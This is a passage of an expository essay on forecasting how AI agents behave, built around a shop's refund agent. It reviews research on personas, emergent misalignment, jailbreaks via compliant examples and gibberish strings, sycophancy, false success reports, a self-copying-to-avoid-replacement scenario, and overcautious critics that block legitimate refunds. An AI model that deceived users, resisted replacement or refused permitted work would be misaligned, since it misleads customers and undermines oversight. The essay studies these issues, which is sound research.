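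Cuhel and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different models in opposite directions, and that models differed markedly in how readily they forgave or exploited a partner in repeated games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also reports drastic differences in how models respond to signals that the other player is similar, although some recent models behaved consistently across games, payoffs and wordings. Behavior in competitive games seems easier to forecast. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on 38 games and found that they converged on rational play in competitive games but diverged in cooperative ones, across both companies and generations of model.

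Details that would not matter to a rational agent can also change how models behave. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the rational choice unchanged, yet *More at Stake* (2026) found that the scale of payoffs changed how models played. When no payoff was above 1, all five models in the study cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the language of the game sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. A shop that switched its agent's tools from dollars to cents should probably test the agent again, even though the change would not affect a rational agent's choices.

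Testing each model a little and extrapolating worked better. Cuhel and colleagues observed a model in 5 to 10 scenarios and forecast its behaviour in others, with an R² of 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best. R², as usually defined, is the skill score from the previous section, with squared error as the score and the average outcome as the reference. At 0.51, the typical error is about 70% as large as that of someone who always forecasts the average, and at 0.70 it is about 55% as large. That is a real gain from ten tests or fewer. But the new scenarios were also games with specified payoffs, unlike a customer's request for help with a leaking kettle.

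### The agent as a character

The second theory starts from how language models learn. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) points out that training text comes from many people who contradict one another, but each document mostly reflects one person's beliefs and aims. To predict the next word well, a model therefore has to infer what sort of person is writing.

Andreas showed this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both. The articles didn't name their authors. A small language model trained on them produced articles of all three kinds in roughly equal numbers, so it held no consistent view until the context supplied an author. Halfway through an article, Andreas could identify the type of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When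 Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, the model wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to commercial assistants. Their "persona selection model", or PSM, is a theory of behaviour and not a language model. It has three premises:

- During *pre-training*, when a model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate a great many characters, or *personas*, both real and fictional.
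- *Post-training*, which turns it into a product, works like evidence about one of them, a character called the Assistant. Each trained reply adds weight to versions of the Assistant that would have given it and takes weight from versions that wouldn't.
- The Assistant's traits largely determine what the product does, so a forecaster should ask what the Assistant would do.

Such evidence could add up quickly. Suppose a model starts with 98% of its weight on a careful Assistant and 2% on a careless one, and the developer trains it on a reply that a careless Assistant is 20 times as likely to give as a careful one. One such reply raises the careless Assistant's weight from 2% to 29%, and a second raises it to 89%. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, and Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this picture stronger than the evidence supports.

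According to PSM, the text of a conversation is also evidence of what the Assistant is like. PSM uses this to explain a known way of getting round safety training, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. These examples make the Assistant appear to be someone who complies with everything.

For the hung payment, PSM predicts, much as the intentional stance does, that the agent will look up the record, because a conscientious shop assistant would. PSM also predicts that the agent's earlier conduct matters. If the agent has already skipped the customer's confirmation, the text now describes a careless assistant, and a false report becomes more likely. An agent with fixed goals would show no such effect. If the shop planted careless steps in the history and the rate of false reports stayed the same over many runs, that would count against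 PSM.

The evidence is mixed. Ward and colleagues found that truthfulness and harmfulness stayed steady through a conversation in some contexts and mirrored the model's earlier answers in others. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors, later errors became more likely. PSM would suggest this result, but a model that simply copies patterns in its context would also make more errors.

### Explanations and predictions

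Most of the evidence that Marks and colleagues offer was already known when they wrote. Their main example is *emergent misalignment*, a result that surprised researchers. Models trained to write insecure code said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. PSM's explanation is that someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious. The effect goes away if the user asks for insecure code during training, because fulfilling a request is not a sign of malice. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said there were 38 American states.

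A commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from decent programmers who don't know better, so the theory would also have fitted a model that learned to write such code and stayed friendly. A co-author replied that the training examples were not ordinary slips. By the co-author's estimate, about a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file without being asked. The co-author added that a null result would not have counted as support. The commenter was unconvinced about the code but conceded that the bird example was harder to explain away. The co-author has the stronger argument on the bird example, but the commenter's main demand, for surprising predictions made in advance, still has to be met.

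PSM does make some predictions. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt secret. It could train the model to answer requests for the prompt with either "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both keep the secret, but "I don't know" is a lie, so PSM predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. At the shop, this training could raise the rate of false refund reports. Marks and colleagues report no test of this prediction, though a developer could run one by training two copies of a model and comparing them.

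The closest thing to a successful prediction comes from PSM, which implies that stories about well-behaved AI systems in the training text should make assistants behave better. A 2026 study by Tice and colleagues found this, and also found that stories about malign systems made assistants behave worse. One of the post's authors said in the discussion that they had finished a first draft before the study appeared. This is weak evidence that PSM predicted the result in advance, since nobody registered the prediction and Anthropic, the authors' employer, had already trained models on such stories.

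*Whether, Not Which* (2026) later reported that emotions can be read from a model's internal states equally well before and after post-training. This fits the theory's claim that post-training reuses what pre-training built. Marks and colleagues had already cited similar findings.

*Story Imprinting* (2026), a harder test, describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people asking other people for advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations where the user turned rude.

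None of those characters was an AI, so on a strict reading of PSM the stories contained no evidence about the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* notes this possible conflict with PSM. The type of character still mattered, because the model picked up habits more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. PSM could explain the result by adding that traits spread between characters who resemble each other, but a forecaster would then need to know which resemblances matter. In another experiment, characters from elite universities influenced the model more than those from other universities, which few people would have predicted.

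### Behaviour that fits no character

Marks and colleagues also list behaviour that their theory does not easily explain. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then apologised and said it was true. Near-gibberish strings found by automated search can make a model comply with harmful requests, even though the strings give no evidence about anyone's character.

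PSM's explanation is that the model is still playing the Assistant, but badly, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This is plausible for arithmetic errors. It also makes PSM harder to refute, because any strange behaviour can be explained as the model playing the Assistant badly. The shop's customers will encounter such behaviour too, and PSM offers no way to estimate how often it happens.

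The larger open question is whether the Assistant is the only source of *agency*, meaning the pursuit of preferred outcomes. On one view, the underlying model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Supporters of this view illustrate it with an alien monster called a shoggoth. On the opposite view, the model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the simulation but has no goals of its own.

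On the *router* view, which lies between these, post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would mislead the user without either character lying. A refund agent could mislead a customer in the same way, and a forecaster who had studied only each character's honesty would miss it.

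One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences also affect the text the model writes for the user. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to toss a coin and set a dice problem, which the model prefers, if it landed heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the same model before post-training was typically close to even.

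A pure text predictor shouldn't do this. But the shoggoth view can explain it as the model's own preference, and the operating-system view can explain it as the Assistant's traits carrying over to other characters. Marks and colleagues conclude that such observations do little to settle which view is right. Whether all agency belongs to the Assistant matters for forecasts of rare, high-stakes behaviour. If it does, knowing the character well is nearly enough to make those forecasts. If it doesn't, a model could behave well in every test and stop when it has a real opportunity to pursue something else.

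PSM may also become less reliable over time. Its authors did not find this happening in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they accept that more post-training could produce agency unlike any character's. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post criticizing reliance on personas to make superintelligent AI safe, argues that the theory is already incomplete.

### One agent, several characters

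A scaffold makes it harder to predict what the Assistant would do, because it may call the model many times with different text. PSM describes a range of possible Assistants rather than a single character that is consistent in every context, and the text of each call narrows that range. In map-reduce delegation, a worker that sees only "is 26 days within the limit?" has little information about what sort of shop assistant it is. A critic told to look for errors is closer to an auditor. The theory therefore predicts each call separately, and the forecaster has to work out their combined effect.

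Predicting what a customer receives from an agent also takes facts about the scaffold, which a description of the agent's character doesn't contain. Suppose the agent drafts a false refund report for 4% of hung payments, and a critic catches three-quarters of those reports. Customers then receive a false report for 1% of hung payments. If the critic can't see the payment record and catches only a fifth, the figure rises to 3.2%, even though the agent and the critic are as honest as before.

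If the scaffold saves notes between conversations, the shop may not be able to treat those conversations as independent. For example, if a note reads "told customer it was done, didn't check", PSM implies that every later call that includes it will lean towards a careless Assistant. One bad run could then raise the rate in hundreds of others.

A faulty scaffold can stop the model from playing the assistant character at all. Programmers often write a prompt with a placeholder, such as "{prompt}", which the software should replace with the user's message. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the placeholder, it responded with many lines of code, apparently continuing a script in which such a placeholder might appear. Asking what a helpful assistant would do does not help forecast this response.

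### Construction and training

Someone who takes Dennett's *design stance* predicts that a system will work as its makers designed it to, without considering its goals. People take this stance towards an alarm clock when they set it and expect it to ring. For an agent, the relevant facts are the scaffold's code and how the developer trained the model.

Predictions are firmer when they rest on the code, like the earlier one that a "confirm" button would end unconfirmed refunds. Where the code leaves the choice to the model, the forecaster looks at what the scaffold adds to the text after the minute's wait. A line such as "payment status unknown, check the record" gives the model an obvious next step. If the scaffold adds nothing, the text goes straight from the refund request to the impatient customer. Refund requests in the training examples probably succeeded most of the time, so if the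 developer also rewarded replies that users liked, the model will most likely say the refund went through. The design stance therefore predicts many more false reports when the scaffold adds nothing than when it adds a clear warning, and equal rates would count against it.

The shop could compare the theories in one experiment by testing the agent on the hung payment with and without the warning, each with a careful and a careless history. An agent that rationally pursues honest service should check the record in all four versions. PSM predicts that the agent's behavior will depend on the history, and the design stance predicts that it will depend on the warning.

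The design stance works less well for the model than for the scaffold, because engineers write only the scaffold line by line. People who knew the training data did not expect emergent misalignment. Still, regularities in training can support numerical forecasts even when nobody fully understands the mechanism.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how far the habit spread to others, such as home repairs. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line,

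Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the habit spreads. Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the slope. The choice of which layers of the network to train did change it for unsafe advice. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose that in both cases 50% unsafe answers on medicine go with 10% on home repairs. If the medical rate then rises to 84%, the rate on home repairs rises to about 26% with the early layers and 18% with the late ones.

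Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the line could forecast a new model by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models broke the pattern. When unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. All five were fairly small models answering questions without tools, and the researchers had deliberately trained the habits into them. To use this method on its refund agent, the shop would need to measure several agents both in ordinary chat and after a hung payment, then fit a line from false statements in the first setting to false reports in the second.

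## Predictions by people and by the agents themselves

A shop without the data to fit such a line could ask its engineers, or the agent itself, to predict what the agent will do. Researchers have tried both, but they have studied agents' predictions much more than people's.

### What people expected

Few studies recorded what people expected of a model before anyone knew the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should commit publicly to their hypotheses before collecting data, because otherwise they can vary prompts, models and settings until they get a result they like. The recorded predictions below are about chatbots and single answers, not about agents that use tools over many steps.

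The best-known case is the emergent misalignment of models trained on insecure code. Before publishing, Owain Evans and his team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones hidden among them, and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to Evans's announcement, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team surveyed both AI researchers and safety researchers. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called it a "little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

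After publication, some people on Twitter said they had expected the result all along. *On Emergent Misalignment*, which collects the reactions, includes Evans's reply that researchers who did not know the results had not expected them. The survey is good evidence against such claims made in hindsight, because its respondents didn't know which results were real. It is weaker evidence of how well researchers forecast in general, because the team ran it on a result that had already surprised them, and because ratings of surprise can't be used to calculate a Brier score.

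In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people in the United States make choices in nine economic problems, then predict the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user. Participants read the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first. The table gives the averages for four of the problems.

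| | People's own choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake, out of 200 | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of triple the stake, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |

The prediction for cooperation was off by a factor of about 5. In all nine problems, people's average prediction was much closer to their own average choice than to GPT-4o's. In eight of them, the prediction differed from their own choice in the direction of GPT-4o's, but by no more than about a fifth of the distance between the two. In the ninth, the bet at 35%, it differed in the opposite direction.

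Participants also projected their own preferences, so those who gave away more tokens expected the chatbot to give away more. Experience with AI tools did not make the predictions more accurate. He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to predict human choices in the same problems. Those predictions were substantially better, so the difficulty lay in predicting the model, not in guessing averages. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect, but projection may last longer because it depends on the person. For example, an engineer who would never announce an unconfirmed refund will probably expect the shop's agent not to either.

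People do better at ranking than at estimating levels. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote system prompts for a chatbot and predicted how strongly each prompt would bring out traits such as respect or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their predictions correlated well with the scores researchers then measured in the model (r = 0.68, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). But participants generally overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones, including sycophancy.

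People who have watched a model work can still misjudge what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that can do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Anyone who sees it solve the harder problem will trust it with the easier one. A model that fails at both would do less damage, because nobody would rely on it. Similarly, an engineer who watches an agent handle a complicated product exchange may stop checking its simple refunds.

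### Agents predicting their own success

A forecaster can ask an agent whether it will succeed at a task or what it would do in a particular situation. The forecaster can also read the agent's latest conclusion and assume the agent will act on it. For a given agent, one of these methods may be reliable even if the others are not.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning because models could otherwise have solved the task before giving an estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

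Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine work contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. Each accepted contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and it began to make money. It had become more reluctant to accept contracts but no better at telling which ones it could complete. Every model's decisions were roughly rational given its own estimates of its chance of success, so the losses came from errors in those estimates.

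In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software problems and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that succeeded, but it also rose slowly in runs that failed, so by the late steps their estimates separated the two less well than at the start. Most OpenAI models became somewhat better at telling the two apart. Models that reason before they answer did no better than the rest.

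In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a second agent built on the same model made the forecasts for 100 harder software tasks. Before the work, this agent could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. The table shows how well its forecasts distinguished the success from the failure in pairs of one each, where 0.5 is chance.

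| | Actual success | Predicted after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

An agent that predicted a 77% chance of success before every task but succeeded at 22% of them would have a Brier score of 0.47. Always predicting 22% would score 0.17, so the agent's skill relative to that baseline is about −1.8. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether the task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

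All three models were better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, but with only 100 tasks the differences could easily be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, about a browser's dark mode, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand and identified finding the exact name of a setting as the main risk. After seeing a tidy piece of code, it gave 82%, but the code failed.

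Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, lowered its estimates of success. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad work, so the reviewer was no better at telling them apart. A team could lower the estimates more easily by correcting them with its own logs. If past tasks rated at 77% succeeded 22% of the time, it can treat a 77% estimate as 22%. This correction fails when the model or the mix of tasks changes, and it doesn't help an agent distinguish tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail.

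Doubt during the work was no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. The estimate fell in successful and failed runs alike. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite in the Sonnet models, which grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it is hard to say why their results differ. A shop would have to check whether its own agent's estimates rise or fall during a task.

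A model's internal activity may contain better information about whether it will succeed than its stated predictions do. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes simple statistical tools that use this activity, before the model writes anything, to predict whether it will get a mathematics or programming problem right. The difficulty they detected was specific to the model and differed systematically from human judgements. The tools require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from a large developer usually doesn't have.

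### Agents describing what they would do

If the shop asks its agent whether it will follow the refund rules, the agent will almost certainly say yes. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents professed strong commitment to compliance in every run, with average scores of at least 4.9 out of 5. Under pressure, they broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the answer was always yes, it couldn't be used to predict which runs would break the rules. A question about the specific scenario might have predicted this better, but the researchers didn't try one.

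Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared general questions with specific ones. They gave 11 models two questionnaires and then four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. One questionnaire covered the Big Five personality traits, with items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other asked about intentions and attitudes towards the task, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in the card game. Each model answered under 54 combinations of settings and prompts, and the researchers checked whether its answers and its behaviour varied together.

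The personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing. When the task followed in the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across card-playing, sycophancy and honesty, about as high as for people. This is useful but modest, since it accounts for only 16% of the variation. On implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes showed more of them. Over all the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −0.53, meaning it tended to do the opposite of what it said.

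Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation between how the models described themselves and how they behaved fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models still described themselves in much the same way, but they behaved differently because the text they were reading no longer included the questionnaire, which had worked partly as an instruction. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between self-description and behaviour across conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions steadier but did not make their behaviour match, so interviewing an agent's character may be a poor way to forecast what the agent will do.

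One possible explanation for the poor results is that personality tests were written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested detail. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their self-reports matched their behaviour only for verbosity.

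Even if a model answers honestly and accurately in a chat, its answer may not predict what it would do as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, illustrate this with a test question in which a model reads that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. A working agent would find the same facts scattered through a company email, chat messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a folder of files. It would have to notice that they mattered and work out what it could do about them. It would also act through tools over many steps instead of answering yes or no. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their case is preliminary and that experiments are needed to determine how far answers predict agents' behavior.

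Self-description has had at least one success, in the discovery of emergent misalignment. Evans's team was testing whether models could describe habits they had learned in training, and asked models trained on insecure code to rate their own alignment from 0 to 100. Their ratings were lower than the original model's. This prompted Jan Betley, a member of the team, to try open-ended questions, which drew malicious answers that the surveyed researchers had not expected. But the same models gave confusing answers about whether they had hidden triggers, and the answers changed when the team threatened them with penalties for lying. A bad self-report is therefore worth investigating, even though self-reports are too unreliable for a good one to provide much reassurance.

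### Stated confidence and action

An agent might also describe its beliefs accurately and then not act on them. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely various future events were, then gave them $100 to bet at the odds from a forecasting site. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the market's odds imply 75%. Even the most consistent model bet in line with its stated beliefs no more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet the other way in a majority of cases. Most of the models could do the arithmetic, since they had handled bets on a fair coin without trouble. Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, because the market's odds are evidence and the models received them only when they had to bet.

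Another of their experiments is closer to the shop's problem, and that defence doesn't apply to it. The models answered trivia questions and stated their confidence. In a separate conversation, they received the same questions with a reliable search tool to use if they were unsure. They tended to search more when they had been less confident, but the link was only moderate, and in a few cases absent. Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent, with an average correlation of only 0.17 between calibration and consistency. A shop therefore can't assume that an agent with accurate doubts about a payment will look up the record.

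Barkan and colleagues found much closer agreement between estimates and decisions, perhaps because their models gave both for the same contract in the same conversation. Agreement also depends on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that contradictions between beliefs and actions are much rarer in the most capable models. They persist in small open models. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), three such models played games with hidden information and stated their beliefs in a separate call. Where the models' actions responded to the state of the game at all, two models' actions matched their stated beliefs 17 to 19 percentage points more often than chance, and the third's did so no more often than chance.

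### From conclusion to action

The gap between what an agent says it will do and what it does nearly closes when the agent acts immediately after stating its decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play Texas Hold'em poker. In some versions, the model reasoned, wrote its decision on a labelled line, and then gave its move in a format the game software could execute. The move contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62% of its responses that contained the label.

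Wang also tried to extract the decision from the model's ordinary prose by searching for phrases such as "should raise". The rate of apparent contradictions rose to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but most of these were search errors. A sentence such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves, and the search often picked the wrong one. A finding that an agent "says one thing and does another" can therefore depend on how the researchers determined what it had said.

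There was a larger gap between the reasoning and the decision. In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to break even. It restated its rule, which was to raise whenever its chance of winning exceeded the break-even point by more than five percentage points, but then only called because the hand had "marginal strength". It misapplied a rule in this way in 218 of its 1,928 fully labelled decisions, or 11%. A forecaster predicting these decisions from the stated numbers and rule would have been wrong each time.

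Nearly all of these errors (99.5%) were too cautious, so a forecaster who knew about the tendency could allow for it. In a separate comparison, telling the model to apply the rule mechanically halved the misapplications, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The pattern may not carry over to other models, since misapplied rules made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek's. It also may not carry over to refunds, where it isn't obvious which choice a model would treat as cautious.

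Agents sometimes ignore what they have just worked out. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a small open model navigating a grid. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then walked into the wall. These examples show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often.

### When to ask the agent

An agent's prediction of its own behavior is most useful when the question is specific, the answer stays in the text the agent reads as it acts, and the action follows immediately. The poker experiment met all three conditions. None of these studies varied only the delay between answer and action, so keeping the answer in the text may matter more than acting immediately.

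Direct involvement in a task helps predict what an agent will do next, but not necessarily whether it will succeed. An agent largely controls whether it sends a message, but whether its code works depends on facts it may have misunderstood. If it reviews the code with the same misunderstanding, it won't notice the mistake.

The shop could apply this by having the scaffold require a labelled line, "payment confirmed" or "payment unknown", before any message about a refund. If the agent writes "unknown", the scaffold can hold the message and look up the record. This would catch guesses that the agent labels "unknown" but miss payments it wrongly labels "confirmed", so the scaffold should sometimes check the confirmed cases too. Requiring the label may also make the agent more careful, so the shop would have to measure the agent's false reports again with the requirement in place.

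A warning that arrives a second before the message can prevent a false report, but it comes too late to help the shop decide whether to release the agent. Before release, the shop could ask the agent what it would do in a specific case, such as when a payment service hangs while the customer waits. The shop would then have to stage that case in separate conversations to check whether the answers predict the agent's behaviour. Since those tests would measure the behaviour directly, the answers would be worth collecting only if they also predicted what the agent does in cases the shop hasn't staged.

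## Experiments that change the scaffold

A staged test measures an agent in one configuration, and configurations change often. An engineer who adds a critic, swaps a tool or splits the work among several agents would like the old test results to hold. Assuming that they do is the "no change" forecast, applied to a new scaffold instead of a new model. Researchers have tested this forecast by keeping the model fixed, changing the software around it and measuring the agent's behaviour again.

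### The same questions in four arrangements

Gringras tested six leading models from early 2026 on 2,617 items. Each model answered first with no scaffold and then with three different scaffolds: a reason-and-act loop, a critic, and map-reduce delegation. Gringras preregistered the study and scored 60,112 runs. A program graded most answers against a key, and a language model graded the rest after Gringras had removed traces of the scaffold from them.

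The items came from four existing benchmarks. One tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, another whether it repeats common misconceptions, and a third whether it refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound alarming. The fourth tests sycophancy. In it, a user with strong opinions asks a question, and the model passes if it resists giving the answer the user would like.

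With no scaffold, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time. The loop and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating two arrangements as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

The map-reduce losses came from the multiple-choice questions on stereotypes and misconceptions. The answer options get lost when the scaffold splits a question among its workers. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold. Answer options were visible in 75 of them at the start, but reached the first worker in none, the second in 3 and the third in 5. The workers were usually answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not received.

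To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions. The table shows how many of the 200 each model answered safely.

| | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

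Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in Llama 4, so the missing options explain much of the drop but not all of it. A shop whose customers write in their own words has no answer options to leave out, but its workers could still miss a customer's ambiguous "ok".

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Map-reduce seemed to make almost no difference on the sycophancy questions. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini 3 Pro because Gringras had no valid sycophancy data for that model.

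| | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

A "no change" forecast would have been off by a factor of only 1.01 for the average across models, but by 1.5 for Opus 4.6 and 2.7 for Llama 4. A company deploys a particular model, so the average is of little use to it. The ranking also changed, with Opus 4.6 falling from most resistant without a scaffold to third under map-reduce.

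Individual answers can also change while a model's overall score barely changes. Gringras included 500 factual questions about AI as a control because they have nothing to do with safety. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Some of that switching may be ordinary variation between identical runs.

The critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on stereotype questions where the right answer is "can't tell" because the passage doesn't say. When the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instruction to look for bias may have pushed the models towards "can't tell" even when the passage gave the answer.

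A follow-up experiment by Gringras supports this explanation. It used chains of four calls and varied only the strength of the instruction to check for bias. The mildest wording changed accuracy on the stereotype questions by less than four points in every model. The strongest wording lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The wording of the review mattered more than the number of steps. A shop that tells a critic to look for unauthorised refunds should therefore check whether the critic also starts blocking legitimate ones.

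Gringras, who built the scaffolds, had also preregistered a prediction for each of four behaviours. The data fully confirmed only the prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy, which fell by 2.1 points. Gringras expected scaffolds to produce more "can't tell" answers to the ambiguous stereotype questions, but only the critic clearly did. Gringras also expected the critic to make models refuse more harmless requests, but the rise from 30.9% to 32.0% was small enough to be chance. The last prediction was that scaffolds would have no effect on the misconception questions, but map-reduce lowered accuracy on them by 19.3 points.

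The study's main limit is that it measured answers rather than actions. It tested bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, which Gringras calls proxies, and no model could delete a database or send money. Opus 4.6 also helped build the testing software, which may have favoured it, although excluding the model only reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### From answers to actions

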